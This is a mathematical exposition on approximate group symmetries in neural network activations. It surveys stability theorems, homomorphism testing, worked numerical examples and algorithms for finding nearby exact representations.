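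*Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry* (Tahmasebi and Weber, 2025) compares how many group elements an averaging scheme needs for exact and approximate symmetry. Each scheme assigns the elements weights that sum to one, and only elements with nonzero weight are counted. Making every function in a sufficiently rich class exactly symmetric requires all |G| elements. To reduce the mean squared asymmetry of every function to a fraction ε of its original value, about (8/3) · log|G| / ε elements are enough. The paper states these results for invariance and shows that equivariance reduces to the same problem.

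With ε = 0.1, this formula gives about 1,130 elements for the permutations of 20 objects, far fewer than the 20! in the group. For S5 it gives 128, which is more than the 120 the group contains. The gap therefore matters for large groups but not for the small ones that interpretability researchers usually study.

The lower bound comes from irreducible representations. A scheme achieves exact symmetry only if its weights cancel every non-trivial irreducible representation that appears in the functions. Sometimes a few group elements are enough. For example, a score that rises and falls once around the clock has opposite values at opposite hours, so averaging over two opposite hours cancels it. But if every irreducible representation appears, the scheme must weight every element of the group equally. For functions of five numbers that S5 permutes, polynomials of degree 14 already require this.

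The upper bound includes a logarithm because one scheme has to work for all functions at once. A researcher with a single network can avoid the logarithm if the input distribution is invariant, because averaging over n independent random group elements then leaves, on average, 1/n of the network's mean squared asymmetry, whatever the size of the group.

Tahmasebi and Weber suggest that their result helps explain why approximate symmetry is so common in data. The result is weak evidence about why trained networks stop short of exact symmetry, because it measures the computation needed to average over a group, and ordinary training does no such averaging.

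### When the matrices themselves are learned

In a hidden layer, the researcher has only the fitted matrices T(g). Because these compose only approximately, undoing a transformation with T(g)⁻¹ introduces a new error, and averaging once no longer gives an exact result. The researcher needs a theorem even to show that an exact representation exists nearby.

Grove, Karcher and Ruh proved the earliest such theorem in 1974. Gowers and Hatami state it for a map μ from a finite or, more generally, compact group to n×n unitary matrices. Let δ be the defect of μ in the normalised Hilbert–Schmidt norm. If δ is at most (π/6)/√n, there is an exact representation by n×n unitary matrices that is within 1.36δ of μ at every group element, in the same norm.

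| Dimension n | Largest defect allowed | Guaranteed distance at that defect |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.052 | 0.071 |
| 4096 | 0.008 | 0.011 |

The theorem requires a very small defect at a width of 4096, which is typical of a language model's layers. The condition limits the square root of the sum of the squared entries of μ(xy) − μ(x)μ(y) to π/6, about 0.52, whatever the width. Small errors in thousands of directions soon add up to more than this. Gowers and Hatami show that the threshold has to shrink in roughly this way as the width grows if the exact matrices must be the same size as the approximate ones.

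The operator norm avoids this problem. Grove, Karcher and Ruh proved a version of the theorem for this norm later in 1974, and Kazhdan (1982), in *On ɛ-representations*, extended it to a wider class of groups. The theorem holds in any dimension. In the version Burger and colleagues state, if a map sends the identity to the identity matrix and its operator-norm defect δ is at most 1/10, then there is an exact representation within δ + 120δ² of it. Gowers and Hatami quote a simpler form, in which a defect δ below 1/200 guarantees an exact representation less than 2δ away. Burger and colleagues also construct maps that are at least δ/2 from every exact representation, so no general guarantee can be smaller than that.

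The constant 120 makes the bound weak near the top of its range. At δ = 0.1 it allows a distance of 1.3, out of a possible 2. Brannan, Matsuda and Séguin (2026), in *Representation stability for compact and discrete quantum groups*, have since proved a much stronger bound of δ + 4δ², which holds whenever δ is below 1/2 and equals 0.14 at δ = 0.1. Their theorem is about quantum groups, a generalisation of groups that includes every finite group.

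This newer theorem is usually the better choice for wide layers. If every direction in a 4096-dimensional space has an error of 0.1, the normalised Hilbert–Schmidt defect is 0.1, which is twelve times the limit in the table. The operator-norm defect is also 0.1, but that is well within the newer theorem's range. Choosing the newer theorem loses little, because any map that meets Grove, Karcher and Ruh's condition has an operator-norm defect of at most 0.52. Their theorem is still useful for its smaller bound when the errors are confined to a few directions and the relevant measure is an average over directions.

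These results all assume unitary matrices. For invertible matrices that may stretch vectors, *Linearization Problems for Lie Algebroids and Lie Groupoids* (Weinstein, 1999) quotes a theorem of de la Harpe and Karoubi that guarantees an exact representation within ε, for ε up to 1/64. Even in the best case, the defect must be at most ε/512, which is about 0.00003 for the largest allowed ε, and few fitted matrices will achieve that. *Straightening Banach-Lie-Group-Valued Almost-Cocycles* (Chirvasitu, 2025) derives both this theorem and Grove, Karcher and Ruh's from a more general one, but gives no explicit thresholds. In practice it is better to whiten the activations first, so that the fitted matrices are nearly unitary, and then to replace each with the nearest unitary matrix.

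### The proof as an algorithm

Burger and colleagues' short proof of Kazhdan's theorem can be run as a program. A† denotes the conjugate transpose of A, which is the ordinary transpose if A is real and the inverse if A is unitary. The procedure starts from unitary matrices μ(h), with the identity matrix for the identity element, and proceeds as follows.

1. Average. Replace μ(h) by μ′(h), the average of μ(x)†μ(xh) over all x in the group.
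2. Restore unitarity. Replace each μ′(h) by the nearest unitary matrix. If the singular value decomposition of μ′(h) is USV†, this is UV†.
3. Repeat with the new matrices until the defect is negligible.

In an exact representation, μ(x)†μ(xh) equals μ(h) for every x. In an approximate one, this product varies slightly with x. Each value is an estimate of what μ(h) should be, and step 1 takes the mean of these estimates. Each estimate is within δ of μ(h), so the mean is too.

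The reason for the rapid improvement is an identity, which one can check by multiplying out the brackets:

average over x of [μ(xg) − μ(x)μ(g)]† [μ(xh) − μ(x)μ(h)]
= μ′(g⁻¹h) − μ′(g)†μ′(h) + [μ′(g) − μ(g)]† [μ′(h) − μ(h)]

On the left, both brackets are violations of the composition law, so each has norm at most δ and the average of their products has norm at most δ². On the right, the last term is also a product of two matrices of norm at most δ. The remaining expression, μ′(g⁻¹h) − μ′(g)†μ′(h), therefore has norm at most 2δ². Since μ′(g)† equals μ′(g⁻¹), this expression is the new matrices' violation of the composition law, and it is of order δ² because the errors of order δ cancel.

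Step 2 undoes a little of this gain. Setting h = g in the bound shows that μ′(g)†μ′(g) is within 2δ² of the identity, so μ′(g) shrinks vectors by a fraction of about δ² at most. Restoring unitarity moves each matrix by no more than that. The composition law involves three matrices, so the defect after a full round is at most about 2δ² + 3δ² = 5δ². A defect of 0.01 falls to at most 0.0005 after one round and to about 0.000001 after two. The first round moves the matrices by little more than δ, and all later rounds together add a multiple of δ², which is why the guarantees have the form δ plus a constant times δ².

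This argument guarantees that each round reduces the defect δ only if 5δ² is smaller than δ, which means δ must be below about 0.2. The procedure may still converge from a larger defect, and trying it takes little computation, since a round for S5 requires 14,400 products of small matrices. If the fitted matrices are real, their averages and the nearest unitary matrices are also real, so the exact representation will be real too.

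The traces of the final matrices identify the representation. For each irreducible representation α with character χ_α, the average of χ_α(g⁻¹) times the trace of ν(g) over the group is the number of copies of α in the exact representation ν. This average is always a whole number for an exact representation.

The mean of several unitary matrices is usually not unitary, which is why the procedure above needs its second step. In each round of their proof, Grove, Karcher and Ruh instead took a centre of mass inside the curved space itself, as Karcher (2014) explains in *Riemannian Center of Mass and so called karcher mean*. To find it, one starts at some point in the space, draws an arrow along the shortest path to each of the given points, averages the arrows, and moves along the result. Repeating this leads to the point where the arrows cancel. For rotations of the plane, this amounts to averaging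 angles.

### A worked example with four elements

The cyclic group with four elements consists of the quarter-turns 0, 1, 2 and 3. One exact representation by phases (complex numbers of length one) sends k to the phase with angle 90k degrees. Each phase acts on the plane as a rotation, so the same example could be written with 2×2 matrices. Suppose the fitted phases have angles of 0, 93, 178 and 271 degrees, with errors of 0, 3, −2 and 1 degrees.

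The largest violation comes from composing the quarter-turn with itself. The fitted quarter-turn is 93 degrees, so applying it twice gives 186 degrees, but the fitted half-turn is 178 degrees. Phases 8 degrees apart are at a distance of 2 sin 4° ≈ 0.14, which is the defect. In one dimension the operator norm and the normalised Hilbert–Schmidt norm are the same, so the defect has this value in all the theorems.

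Kazhdan's theorem does not apply, because 0.14 exceeds 1/10. Grove, Karcher and Ruh's limit for n = 1 is 0.52, which is above 0.14, so their theorem guarantees an exact representation within 1.36 × 0.14 ≈ 0.19. Brannan and colleagues' bound is 0.14 + 4 × 0.14² ≈ 0.22. The nearest exact representation has angles 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The largest error is 3 degrees, so the true distance is 2 sin 1.5° ≈ 0.05, well below both bounds.

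One round of the algorithm almost finds the exact symmetry. For the quarter-turn, the four estimates have errors of 3, −5, 3 and −1 degrees, which are the differences between the errors of successive elements. Because these add up to zero, the mean of the four phases has an angle close to 90 degrees, at 90.0009. Its length is 0.998, which step 2 restores to 1. The half-turn becomes exactly 180 degrees and the three-quarter-turn 269.9991. The defect falls from 0.14 to 0.00003, well below 5δ², because phases commute and their second-order errors affect only the lengths. Averaging the angles instead, as in Grove, Karcher and Ruh's proof, gives exactly 90, 180 and 270 degrees in a single step.

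The theorem shows, from the defect alone, that an exact representation exists within 0.19. The algorithm produces one at a measured distance of 0.052. A researcher who can run the algorithm should report the measured distance, which is an upper limit on the distance to the nearest exact representation even if the algorithm has not found the nearest one. Because the defect is at most three times the distance to the nearest exact representation, that distance is also at least 0.047. It therefore lies between 0.047 and 0.052, and finding this range doesn't require knowing the true answer.

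Applying this result to the network, rather than just to the fitted matrices, requires a further inference. If T(g)φ(x) is within ε of the activations φ(gx), and the exact matrices ν(g) are within D of T(g) in operator norm, then ν(g)φ(x) is within ε + D‖φ(x)‖ of φ(gx). If the fitted matrices describe the activations poorly, an exact representation very close to them will too. The researcher should therefore also measure the error of ν on held-out activations.

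### Rounding a single matrix

For a cyclic group, one matrix determines the whole representation. For a clock with m hours, let A be the fitted matrix for a shift of one hour. If A to the power m were exactly the identity, the powers of A would form an exact representation, but it is usually only close to the identity.

If A is unitary, its eigenvalues are complex numbers of absolute value 1, and raising A to the power m multiplies their angles by m. So A to the power m is the identity exactly when every angle is a multiple of 360/m degrees. To find an exact representation, the researcher computes the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of A, rounds each angle to the nearest such multiple, and builds a matrix B from the rounded eigenvalues and the original eigenvectors. No unitary matrix whose m-th power is the identity is closer to A in operator norm than B.

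If A to the power m is within a small distance η of the identity, each angle multiplied by m is within about η radians of a whole number of turns. Each angle is then within about η/m of a permitted value, so B is within about η/m of A. The error grows with each hour and is at most about kη/m after k hours. The 29-degree clock falls 12 degrees short over twelve hours, so the correction is one degree per hour.

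Rounding also corrects the shrinkage that ridge regression causes. If the fitted matrix is 0.9 times the true rotation of a twelve-hour clock, its twelfth power is 0.28 times the identity, a large error even though every eigenvalue has the correct angle. Resetting the eigenvalues' lengths to 1 recovers the rotation exactly.

Groups that need more than one generator are harder, because the generators must also combine correctly. For example, the permutations of three objects can act on the plane with two of the swaps as reflections in lines 60 degrees apart. If the fitted lines are 58 degrees apart, each reflection still squares to the identity, so rounding them separately changes nothing. But performing one after the other rotates the plane by 116 degrees, and three such rotations make 348 degrees instead of 360. Repeated averaging over the whole group can correct this, since it uses every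 product at once.

When m is large, rounding can also make almost any matrix appear to have clock structure. With 113 hours, the permitted angles are only 3.2 degrees apart, so every angle is within 1.6 degrees of one of them. Any unitary matrix, even a random one, therefore lies within 0.028 of a matrix whose 113th power is the identity. The small distance between A and B is thus not evidence of clock structure. A better test compares B^k with the separately fitted matrix for a shift of k hours, for every k. An error of 1.5 degrees in one step grows to 84 degrees after 56 steps, so a matrix unrelated to the clock will usually fail.

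## Symmetry that holds for most cases or only some

The theorems of the previous section require every pair of elements to compose almost correctly. But a network can compose most pairs perfectly and get a few badly wrong, and one bad pair can make the largest defect too large for those theorems to apply. Other theorems cover this case because they depend on how often composition fails, regardless of how large each failure is.

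### Checking random pairs

Let f be a map from one finite group to another, and let δ be the share of pairs (x, y) for which f(xy) differs from f(x)f(y). If δ is below 1/6, some exact homomorphism disagrees with f on at most a share 2δ of the elements. For example, if 3 percent of pairs fail, some homomorphism matches f on at least 94 percent of the elements. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld proved the basic result in 1990, and *Stability of approximate group actions* (Becker and Chapman, 2020) states it in this form.

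A pair passes only if the two sides are exactly equal. Fitted matrices almost never meet this standard, so a researcher must first decode each one to a member of a finite group, such as the nearest rotation by a multiple of 30 degrees. Decoding can hide a deviation. On the clock with hours 29 degrees apart, each hour is at most 11 degrees from its correct position, so every hour rounds correctly and all 144 pairs pass. The theorem then describes only the decoded map, and the researcher still has to report the deviation of up to 11 degrees.

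### The majority vote

If f obeyed the law exactly, f(xy)f(y)⁻¹ would equal f(x) for every y. The proof therefore constructs the homomorphism g by setting g(x) to the most common value of f(xy)f(y)⁻¹ over all y. Dana Moshkovitz's 2016 lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare give the argument for maps from strings of bits to single bits. It extends to other finite groups as follows.

1. Every vote has a clear winner. The votes of two random elements y and z agree whenever f(xy) = f(xz)f(z⁻¹y) and f(y) = f(z)f(z⁻¹y), because the factor f(z⁻¹y) cancels. Each equation is the composition law for a uniformly random pair, so each fails with probability δ. Two random votes therefore agree with probability at least 1 − 2δ, which is more than 2/3. This is possible only if the winner has more than 2/3 of the votes.
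2. The winners form a homomorphism. For a random z, each of the equations g(x) = f(xyz)f(yz)⁻¹, g(y) = f(yz)f(z)⁻¹ and g(xy) = f(xyz)f(z)⁻¹ fails with probability below 1/3. Some z must therefore satisfy all three, and multiplying the first two gives g(x)g(y) = g(xy).
3. The homomorphism is close to f. Wherever f(x) differs from g(x), fewer than half the votes support f(x), so more than half the pairs (x, y) fail. The share of such elements can therefore be at most 2δ.

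The vote also gives the homomorphism's exact value at one chosen element x without computing the others. Course notes from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, consider a function f that agrees with a homomorphism on at least 7/8 of its inputs. Each vote is then right with probability at least 3/4, so the most common of a few dozen votes is almost certainly correct. A researcher can compare that result with f(x) to find out whether x is an exception.

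At most one homomorphism can match f on more than three quarters of the group's elements. If two did, they would agree with each other on more than half of the elements. The elements on which two homomorphisms agree form a subgroup, and a subgroup smaller than the whole group contains at most half of it, so the two would have to agree everywhere.

The limit of 1/6 can be raised. Mittal and Roy (2025), in *A General Framework for Low Soundness Homomorphism Testing*, report that a similar guarantee holds for all finite groups as long as fewer than 2/9 of pairs fail, but that it can fail at 2/9. Moshkovitz's notes give an example on a nine-hour clock, where the map rounds each hour to the nearest multiple of three. The law fails only when both hours leave remainder 1 on division by three or both leave remainder 2, which is 2/9 of pairs. Yet no homomorphism matches the map on more than a third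 of the hours. Mittal and Roy describe other maps with the same failure rate that are much further from any homomorphism, including one from a 243-hour clock to an 81-hour clock that agrees with each homomorphism on at most one hour in 81. Researchers also decode by rounding, so a decoder that is too coarse could produce this kind of failure by itself.

### How many pairs to check

Suppose f disagrees with every homomorphism on at least a share ε of the elements, where ε is at most 1/3. The theorem implies that a random pair fails with probability at least ε/2. The number of independent pairs needed to see a failure with probability 1 − α is

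k = log α / log(1 − ε/2)

To detect 10 percent disagreement with 99 percent confidence, the researcher sets ε = 0.1 and α = 0.01 and gets k = 89.8, or 90 pairs. This number does not depend on the size of the group. For S5, 90 pairs are a small fraction of the 14,400 in the table, but a twelve-hour clock has only 144 pairs, so it is simpler to check them all.

This test rejects f at the first failure, which suits a map that is supposed to be exact. If the researcher expects some failures, estimating δ is more useful. For example, 20 failures in 1,000 random pairs give a 95 percent confidence interval for δ of about 1.2 to 3.1 percent. If δ is at the upper end of that interval, some homomorphism disagrees with f on at most about 6 percent of elements.

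Sometimes each value of f is a large object. If a network tracks which of n states a system is in, and each group element rearranges the states, then f(x) is a permutation of n states, and reading all of it takes n evaluations. Becker and Chapman's second test avoids reading the whole permutation by choosing two group elements x and y and one state s at random. It checks only whether f(xy) sends s to the same state as applying f(y) and then f(x).

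Here the disagreement ε is an average over both group elements and states, and the exact homomorphism may act on slightly more than n states. If every such homomorphism disagrees with f by at least ε, the test rejects with probability at least ε/2913. For 10 percent disagreement and 99 percent confidence, the formula now gives about 134,000 samples instead of 90. The increase comes from the constant in the proof. Because the proof gives only a lower bound on the rejection rate, the test may detect actual deviations with far fewer samples. A network that tracks the 120 arrangements of five objects has 120³ = 1,728,000 combinations, so even 134,000 samples would take less work than checking them all. A clock acting on its own twelve hours has only 1,728 combinations, so checking them all would take less work than sampling.

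Using this test on a network is an inference. The researcher has to decode the fitted matrices to states, and the result is a permutation only if no two states map to the same state.

### Rare inputs and natural data

A small failure rate does not guarantee that f is right at any particular input. Suppose a group has a million elements and f is wrong at just one of them. A pair can fail only if it contains that element or has it as its product, so about three pairs in a million fail, and a sample of 90 has only a 0.03 percent chance of revealing the error. By the formula above, it takes about 9 million pairs to guarantee a 99 percent chance of detecting such an error, which is more than the number of elements. A few dozen votes will check an input that the researcher knows is important, but this doesn't help with inputs that nobody thinks to check.

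The exceptions may also be concentrated in one part of the data. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) studied networks trained on modular addition with some training answers replaced by wrong ones. Without regularisation (usually a penalty on large weights), a network could learn to answer unseen sums correctly and still reproduce the wrong answers it had trained on. A researcher who tested such a network only on unseen sums would miss these failures. With regularisation, the networks often gave the true answer even for the corrupted examples.

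The theorems assume that x and y are independent and that every element is equally likely. The majority vote relies on this because it makes every value of the product xy equally likely. Pairs from natural data rarely have this property. Consider a map from a 100-hour clock to a 1,000-hour clock that sends each hour k to the hour with the same number. If the data contain only hours below 50, the map preserves addition for all 2,500 possible pairs. But a true homomorphism must send 1 to a multiple of 10, because adding the image of 1 to itself 100 times must give zero. Any such homomorphism agrees with this map only at zero. Uniform sampling would reveal the failure, because 49.5 percent of all pairs have a sum of 100 or more, and the map fails on every one of them.

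An and Du measured homomorphism error in language transformers as an average over phrases from the training data. A low value is therefore evidence about similar phrases, weighted by how often they occur. It would not support the conclusion of the Blum–Luby–Rubinfeld theorem even if the error were not a continuous quantity.

Fleming and Yoshida (2019), in *Distribution-Free Testing of Linear Functions on R^n*, deal with this problem for additive functions, those with f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), when the data follow an unknown distribution. The problem arises even with a standard Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. If x follows it, p − x does not unless p is zero, so the votes for p come from differently distributed inputs. Fleming and Yoshida scale p down until the shift hardly matters, then scale the answer back up.

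Their test first checks the law on Gaussian samples and uses votes to construct the exact additive function. It then compares f with that function on samples from the real distribution. The number of evaluations grows only as (1/ε) log(1/ε), whatever the dimension n. *An Optimal Tester for k-Linear* (2020) describes a similar extension of the Blum–Luby–Rubinfeld test for functions of bits, which needs a number of evaluations proportional to 1/ε.

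A researcher with a network can often follow the same plan by testing the law on specially chosen inputs and then measuring agreement on natural ones. Being able to choose the inputs is important. Fleming and Yoshida prove that a linearity tester limited to the values of f at randomly sampled points needs a number of samples at least proportional to n.

### When the law holds for a small share of pairs

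A homomorphism can describe half of a function's inputs even when most pairs fail. Suppose f follows an exact homomorphism on a random half of its inputs and takes random values on the rest. A pair is sure to pass only if x, y and xy all fall in the half where f follows the homomorphism, which happens for about one pair in eight. The failure rate is then close to 7/8, far above 2/9.

The polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa theorem shows that something similar must happen whenever the pass rate is not negligible, at least for strings of bits that add without carrying. Katalin Marton conjectured it, and Gowers, Green and colleagues (2023) proved it in *On a conjecture of Marton*. The form of the theorem for approximate homomorphisms applies to any function f from strings of m bits to strings of n bits that satisfies f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for at least a share 1/K of pairs. It guarantees that some exact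 homomorphism agrees with f on at least a share c/K^C of inputs, where c and C are positive constants that do not depend on m or n. The paper does not work out these constants.

Marton's original conjecture is that if a set A of bit strings has at most K times as many distinct sums as members, it lies within at most 2K^C cosets of a subgroup no larger than A, for some constant C. The proof gives C = 12, which Jyun-Jie Liao later improved to 9. Imre Ruzsa's earlier bound was 2K² · 2^(K⁴) cosets. For K = 10, that bound has more than 3,000 digits, whereas 2K⁹ is two billion.

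This applies to a map f through its graph, the set of all points (x, f(x)). If f is a homomorphism, the graph is a subgroup, because the sum of any two of its points is also in it. If the homomorphism law holds only for some pairs, some of the sums are still in the graph. Earlier theorems show that the graph then has a sizeable subset with few distinct sums. Marton's conjecture implies that a few cosets of a subgroup cover this subset, and one can recover a linear map from these cosets.

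The theorem does not provide an efficient way to find the map, but Castro-Silva, Briët and colleagues (2026) give one in *An algorithmic Polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa theorem*. Their algorithm requires a slightly different condition, that f(x₁) + f(x₂) = f(x₃) + f(x₄) for at least a share 1/K of the cases where x₁ + x₂ = x₃ + x₄. With probability at least 2/3, it finds a matrix M and a vector v such that f(x) = Mx + v on a share of inputs polynomial in 1/K. For a fixed K, the number of evaluations grows only slightly faster than (m + n)², although the number of inputs doubles with every added bit.

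These results are much less useful for clock arithmetic. *Marton's Conjecture in abelian groups with bounded torsion* (Gowers, Green and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem about sets to every commutative group in which adding m copies of any element gives zero. The bound becomes (2K) to a power of order m³. For the 113-hour clock, m³ is about 1.4 million, so the bound is vastly larger than the clock. But that clock has only 113 homomorphisms to itself, and a researcher can compare f with each of them. For larger cyclic groups and some non-commutative ones, Mittal and Roy give new tests that still work at low pass rates. The tests choose a few elements and check whether a single homomorphism matches f on all of them.

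### Tables that are partly associative

A researcher may have a network's complete table of answers without knowing which group it follows, if any. If x∘y is the network's answer to the pair (x, y), the table belongs to a group when every symbol appears exactly once in each row and column and the associative law (x∘y)∘z = x∘(y∘z) holds for all triples. Gowers and Long (2019) ask in *Partial associativity and rough approximate groups* what follows if only some triples satisfy the associative law. They allow gaps in the table, but no symbol may appear twice in the same row or column.

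Gowers and Long cite a theorem of Elad Levi's showing that when nearly all triples are associative, some group of about the same size matches the table on almost every pair. But when only a small fixed share of triples are associative, there is no guarantee that a group matches some fixed share of the table.

The counterexample takes a finite list of rotations of three-dimensional space, evenly spread and a small distance apart, and defines x∘y as the listed rotation nearest to the true product. A fixed share of triples are associative, however fine the spacing. But *On a conjecture of Gowers and Long* (Green, 2019) proves that the share of pairs on which any group can match this multiplication table shrinks to zero as the spacing does. Part of the proof uses Kazhdan's theorem, which shows that any such near-match from a finite group is close to a finite group of rotations. Apart from a few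 small ones, those groups contain only turns about one axis and half-turns about axes perpendicular to it, so most rotations are far from all of their elements.

In place of the false statement, Gowers and Long prove a weaker one, that part of the table always approximately matches part of a metric group (a group with a distance that composition preserves). Different symbols correspond to points at least 1 apart, and each product lands within 1/b of the correct point, for any chosen whole number b. If a share ε of triples are associative, this part makes up at least a share ε^(b^(26b)) of the table. Even for b = 2, the exponent is about 4.5 × 10¹⁵, so the guaranteed share is too small to be useful for a real table.

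A network that stored rotations with limited precision might produce a table like the rounded one. Failing to find a finite group behind its answers would then not rule out an exact symmetry, because the underlying group could be the continuous group of rotations. This inference comes from a theorem about tables and does not show that any trained network behaves this way.

### Naming the part that fits

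A researcher can name the homomorphism and give the share of exceptions when few pairs fail, but there may be no single homomorphism to name when many do. Suppose f follows one linear map on a random half of its inputs and a very different one on the other half. About a quarter of pairs pass, and calling either map "the symmetry the network has learned" would leave out half the inputs.

A linear map can also fit part of the inputs by chance. On strings of m bits, some linear map matches any given function on any m linearly independent inputs. With seven bits, every function, even a random one, therefore agrees with some linear map on at least 7 of its 128 inputs. Researchers who claim a symmetry on part of the inputs should define that part by a rule that does not depend on the fit, such as "strings that begin with 0", and test the claim on inputs they did not use to find the map.

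The law can also hold in one component of the network instead of on a subset of inputs. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks on half of the sums modulo 113, with up to 80 percent of the training answers wrong. At 80 percent, about 5,100 of the 12,769 sums had wrong answers, and memorising them made the networks much less accurate on unseen sums. Liu and Lu then kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's output weights and the same frequency in its input weights. The reduced network answered unseen sums almost perfectly, while the discarded frequencies mainly reproduced the wrong answers.

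Filtering makes each neuron periodic, so the periodicity is not evidence of a learned rule. But addition also requires the phases of a neuron's two sets of input weights to sum to the phase of its output weights, which the filter does not enforce. In a network trained with 30 percent wrong answers, the phases nearly met this requirement. "The network adds modulo 113" would be a poor description of the full network's answers at 80 percent noise but a good description of the component that Liu and Lu extracted.

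## When no exact symmetry of the same size is near

Even if a researcher checks every pair of group elements and finds only small errors, there may be no exact representation of the same size nearby. Whether this can happen depends on the group, the norm and the number of dimensions. If the researcher checks only some pairs, the claim can fail in other ways too.

### One dimension short

In *Inverse and stability theorems for approximate representations of finite groups*, Gowers and Hatami build an example by removing one dimension from an exact representation. Take the group of even permutations of 101 objects, those that need an even number of swaps. Its smallest nontrivial irreducible representation, ρ, has 100 dimensions. Let f(x) be the 99×99 matrix left after deleting the last row and column of ρ(x).

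Multiplying two of these smaller matrices leaves out a single term:

f(xy) − f(x)f(y) = (last column of ρ(x)) · (last row of ρ(y))

where the column and the row each lose their last entry. Both have length at most 1, so the error affects one direction and has an operator norm of at most 1. Its normalised Hilbert–Schmidt norm is at most 1/√99, or about 0.10. The matrices f(x) are not quite unitary, but replacing each with the nearest unitary matrix raises the defect to 4/√n at most, where n is the number of dimensions kept. In large dimensions this is as small as one likes.

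No exact 99-dimensional representation is close to f. Every such representation consists of copies of the trivial one, so it sends every permutation to the identity matrix. The traces of the matrices f(x) average to zero over the group, so the root-mean-square distance from f(x) to the identity is about 1.41. This distance does not shrink as n grows.

Most permutations send the deleted direction almost entirely into the span of the other 99, so for most pairs the error has operator norm close to 1. Kazhdan's theorem therefore does not apply.

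Keeping only the leading principal components of the activations (the directions in which they vary most) could produce this situation in a network, although this is an inference. Suppose a layer carries ρ exactly and the inputs include all their own transformed copies. The covariance of the activations then commutes with every matrix of ρ, and because ρ is irreducible, the only symmetric matrices that do so are multiples of the identity. The activations therefore vary equally in all 100 directions, and Lin and colleagues' rule of keeping 99 percent of the variance would keep 99 of them. Least squares would then return exactly the matrices f(x), with an error of about 10 percent of the size of the activations. Placing the cut-off between components with nearly equal variances is therefore risky.

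### Allowing a slightly different dimension

Gowers and Hatami proved that if the defect is small, an exact representation of slightly different dimension is always near. De Chiffre, Ozawa and Thom extended this to amenable groups in *Operator algebraic approach to inverse and stability theorems for amenable groups* (2017). A group is amenable if one can average any bounded function over it consistently, which is possible for all finite groups and all commutative groups.

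Becker and Chapman quote the theorem with explicit constants. Let μ map an amenable group to n×n unitary matrices, with a defect of at most δ in the normalised Hilbert–Schmidt norm. Then there is an exact unitary representation ν in N dimensions, where N is at least n and at most (1 + 2500δ²)n, and a length-preserving map T from n dimensions into N, such that

‖μ(x) − T†ν(x)T‖_hs ≤ 211δ for every x.

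The matrix T†ν(x)T is ν(x) cut down to n dimensions, as in the example.

At δ = 0.01 the bound is 2.11, which is uninformative because two unitary matrices are never more than 2 apart, even if one of them is cut down. At δ = 0.001 the bound is 0.211, and N can exceed n by at most 0.25 percent, or 10 dimensions for a layer of width 4096.

De Chiffre and colleagues restate Gowers and Hatami's theorem for finite groups with better constants. For any δ below 1/16, the distance is below 42δ and the dimension is at most n/(1 − 4δ²). At δ = 0.01, the distance is below 0.42, and a layer of width 4096 needs at most one more dimension. An analyst with a finite group should use these figures rather than the larger constants, which are for infinite groups.

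For a finite group G, De Chiffre and colleagues' proof leads to a procedure for finding the exact representation and its dimension.

1. Send each n-dimensional vector v to the list of vectors μ(y)†v, one for each y in G, divided by √|G|. Call this map U. The group acts exactly on such lists by rearranging their entries.
2. Form the matrix UU†, which projects onto the lists that come from some v. Average it over the group's action to get a matrix A, which commutes with that action.
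3. Keep the eigenvectors of A with eigenvalues above 1/2. The group's action on the space they span is an exact representation.

If μ is already exact, A has n eigenvalues equal to 1 and the rest are 0. If μ is approximate, the eigenvalues cluster near 1 and 0, and the number near 1 is the dimension of the exact representation. For the 99×99 matrices f(x), a short calculation shows that A has exactly 100 nonzero eigenvalues, all equal to (99/100)², or about 0.98, so the procedure recovers the deleted dimension. A has n|G| rows, which is only 480 for four-dimensional matrices and S5, but for the even permutations of 101 objects A is far too large for the procedure to be practical.

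De Chiffre and colleagues conclude that, for an amenable group, such a counterexample can only come from cutting down an exact representation. A researcher who finds no exact representation of the expected size should therefore look for a slightly larger one, provided the defect is small enough for the theorem to be informative.

### One point short

The same problem occurs when the group elements act as permutations, as when a researcher decodes a network's activations into a finite set of states. Let the distance between two permutations be the share of points they send to different places. Becker and Chapman take an exact action that can carry any point to any other, and delete one point. Any permutation that used to send a point x to the deleted point now sends x to where it used to send the deleted point.

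On the 113-hour clock, deleting one hour leaves 112. For any pair of altered shifts, composition fails on at most two hours, so the defect is at most 2/112, or 1.8 percent. But the only exact homomorphism from the clock's shifts to permutations of 112 points sends every shift to the permutation that moves nothing, because 113 is prime and a permutation that first returns to its start after 113 steps must contain a cycle of 113 points. The altered shifts, apart from the shift by zero, move every remaining hour, so their distance from this homomorphism is 1, the maximum. For a general group, Becker and Chapman prove that the distance is at least 1/2 − 1/(n − 1) for some element, where n is the original number of points.

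Restoring the missing hour gives an exact homomorphism that is one hour larger. Mathematicians call a group strictly stable if a small defect guarantees a nearby exact homomorphism of the same size, and flexibly stable if the exact one may be slightly larger. Glebsky and Rivera had already proved that every finite group is strictly stable in permutations, with an exact homomorphism at a distance of at most C times the defect. However, C depends on the group, and the deleted-hour example shows that no single C works for all clocks.

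Becker and Chapman's flexible theorem has constants that work for every amenable group. If an approximate action on n points has defect δ, some exact action on at most (1 + 1218δ)n points is within 2039δ of the approximate one, counting each added point as a disagreement. Two different permutations disagree on at least two points, so a nonzero defect is at least 2/n. The bound is therefore informative only if there are more than about 4,000 states or the defect is zero. In the clock example the bound is 36, although the true distance to the full clock is 2/113.

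Applying this to a network is again an inference. If a decoder never outputs one of the states, perhaps because that state is rare in its training data, an exact 113-hour clock could look like an approximate action on 112 hours.

### Groups with no exact representation nearby

For some infinite groups, a map can have a tiny defect but still be far from every exact representation of the same dimension. The standard example is the free group on two generators. Its elements are strings of the symbols a and b and their inverses, and the only rule is that a symbol and its inverse cancel when they are next to each other.

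Burger and colleagues describe a construction by P. Rolli. It assigns a unitary matrix within δ/3 of the identity to each power of a and each power of b, with inverse matrices for inverse powers. A string's matrix is the product of the matrices for its runs of the same symbol. When two strings are joined, runs that cancel completely cause no error. After that, at most one run from each string merges into a new run. The error depends only on the matrices for these three runs, each within δ/3 of the identity, so the defect is at most δ. Yet the matrices can be chosen, in any dimension, so that every exact representation of that dimension is at least 2 − δ/3 away.

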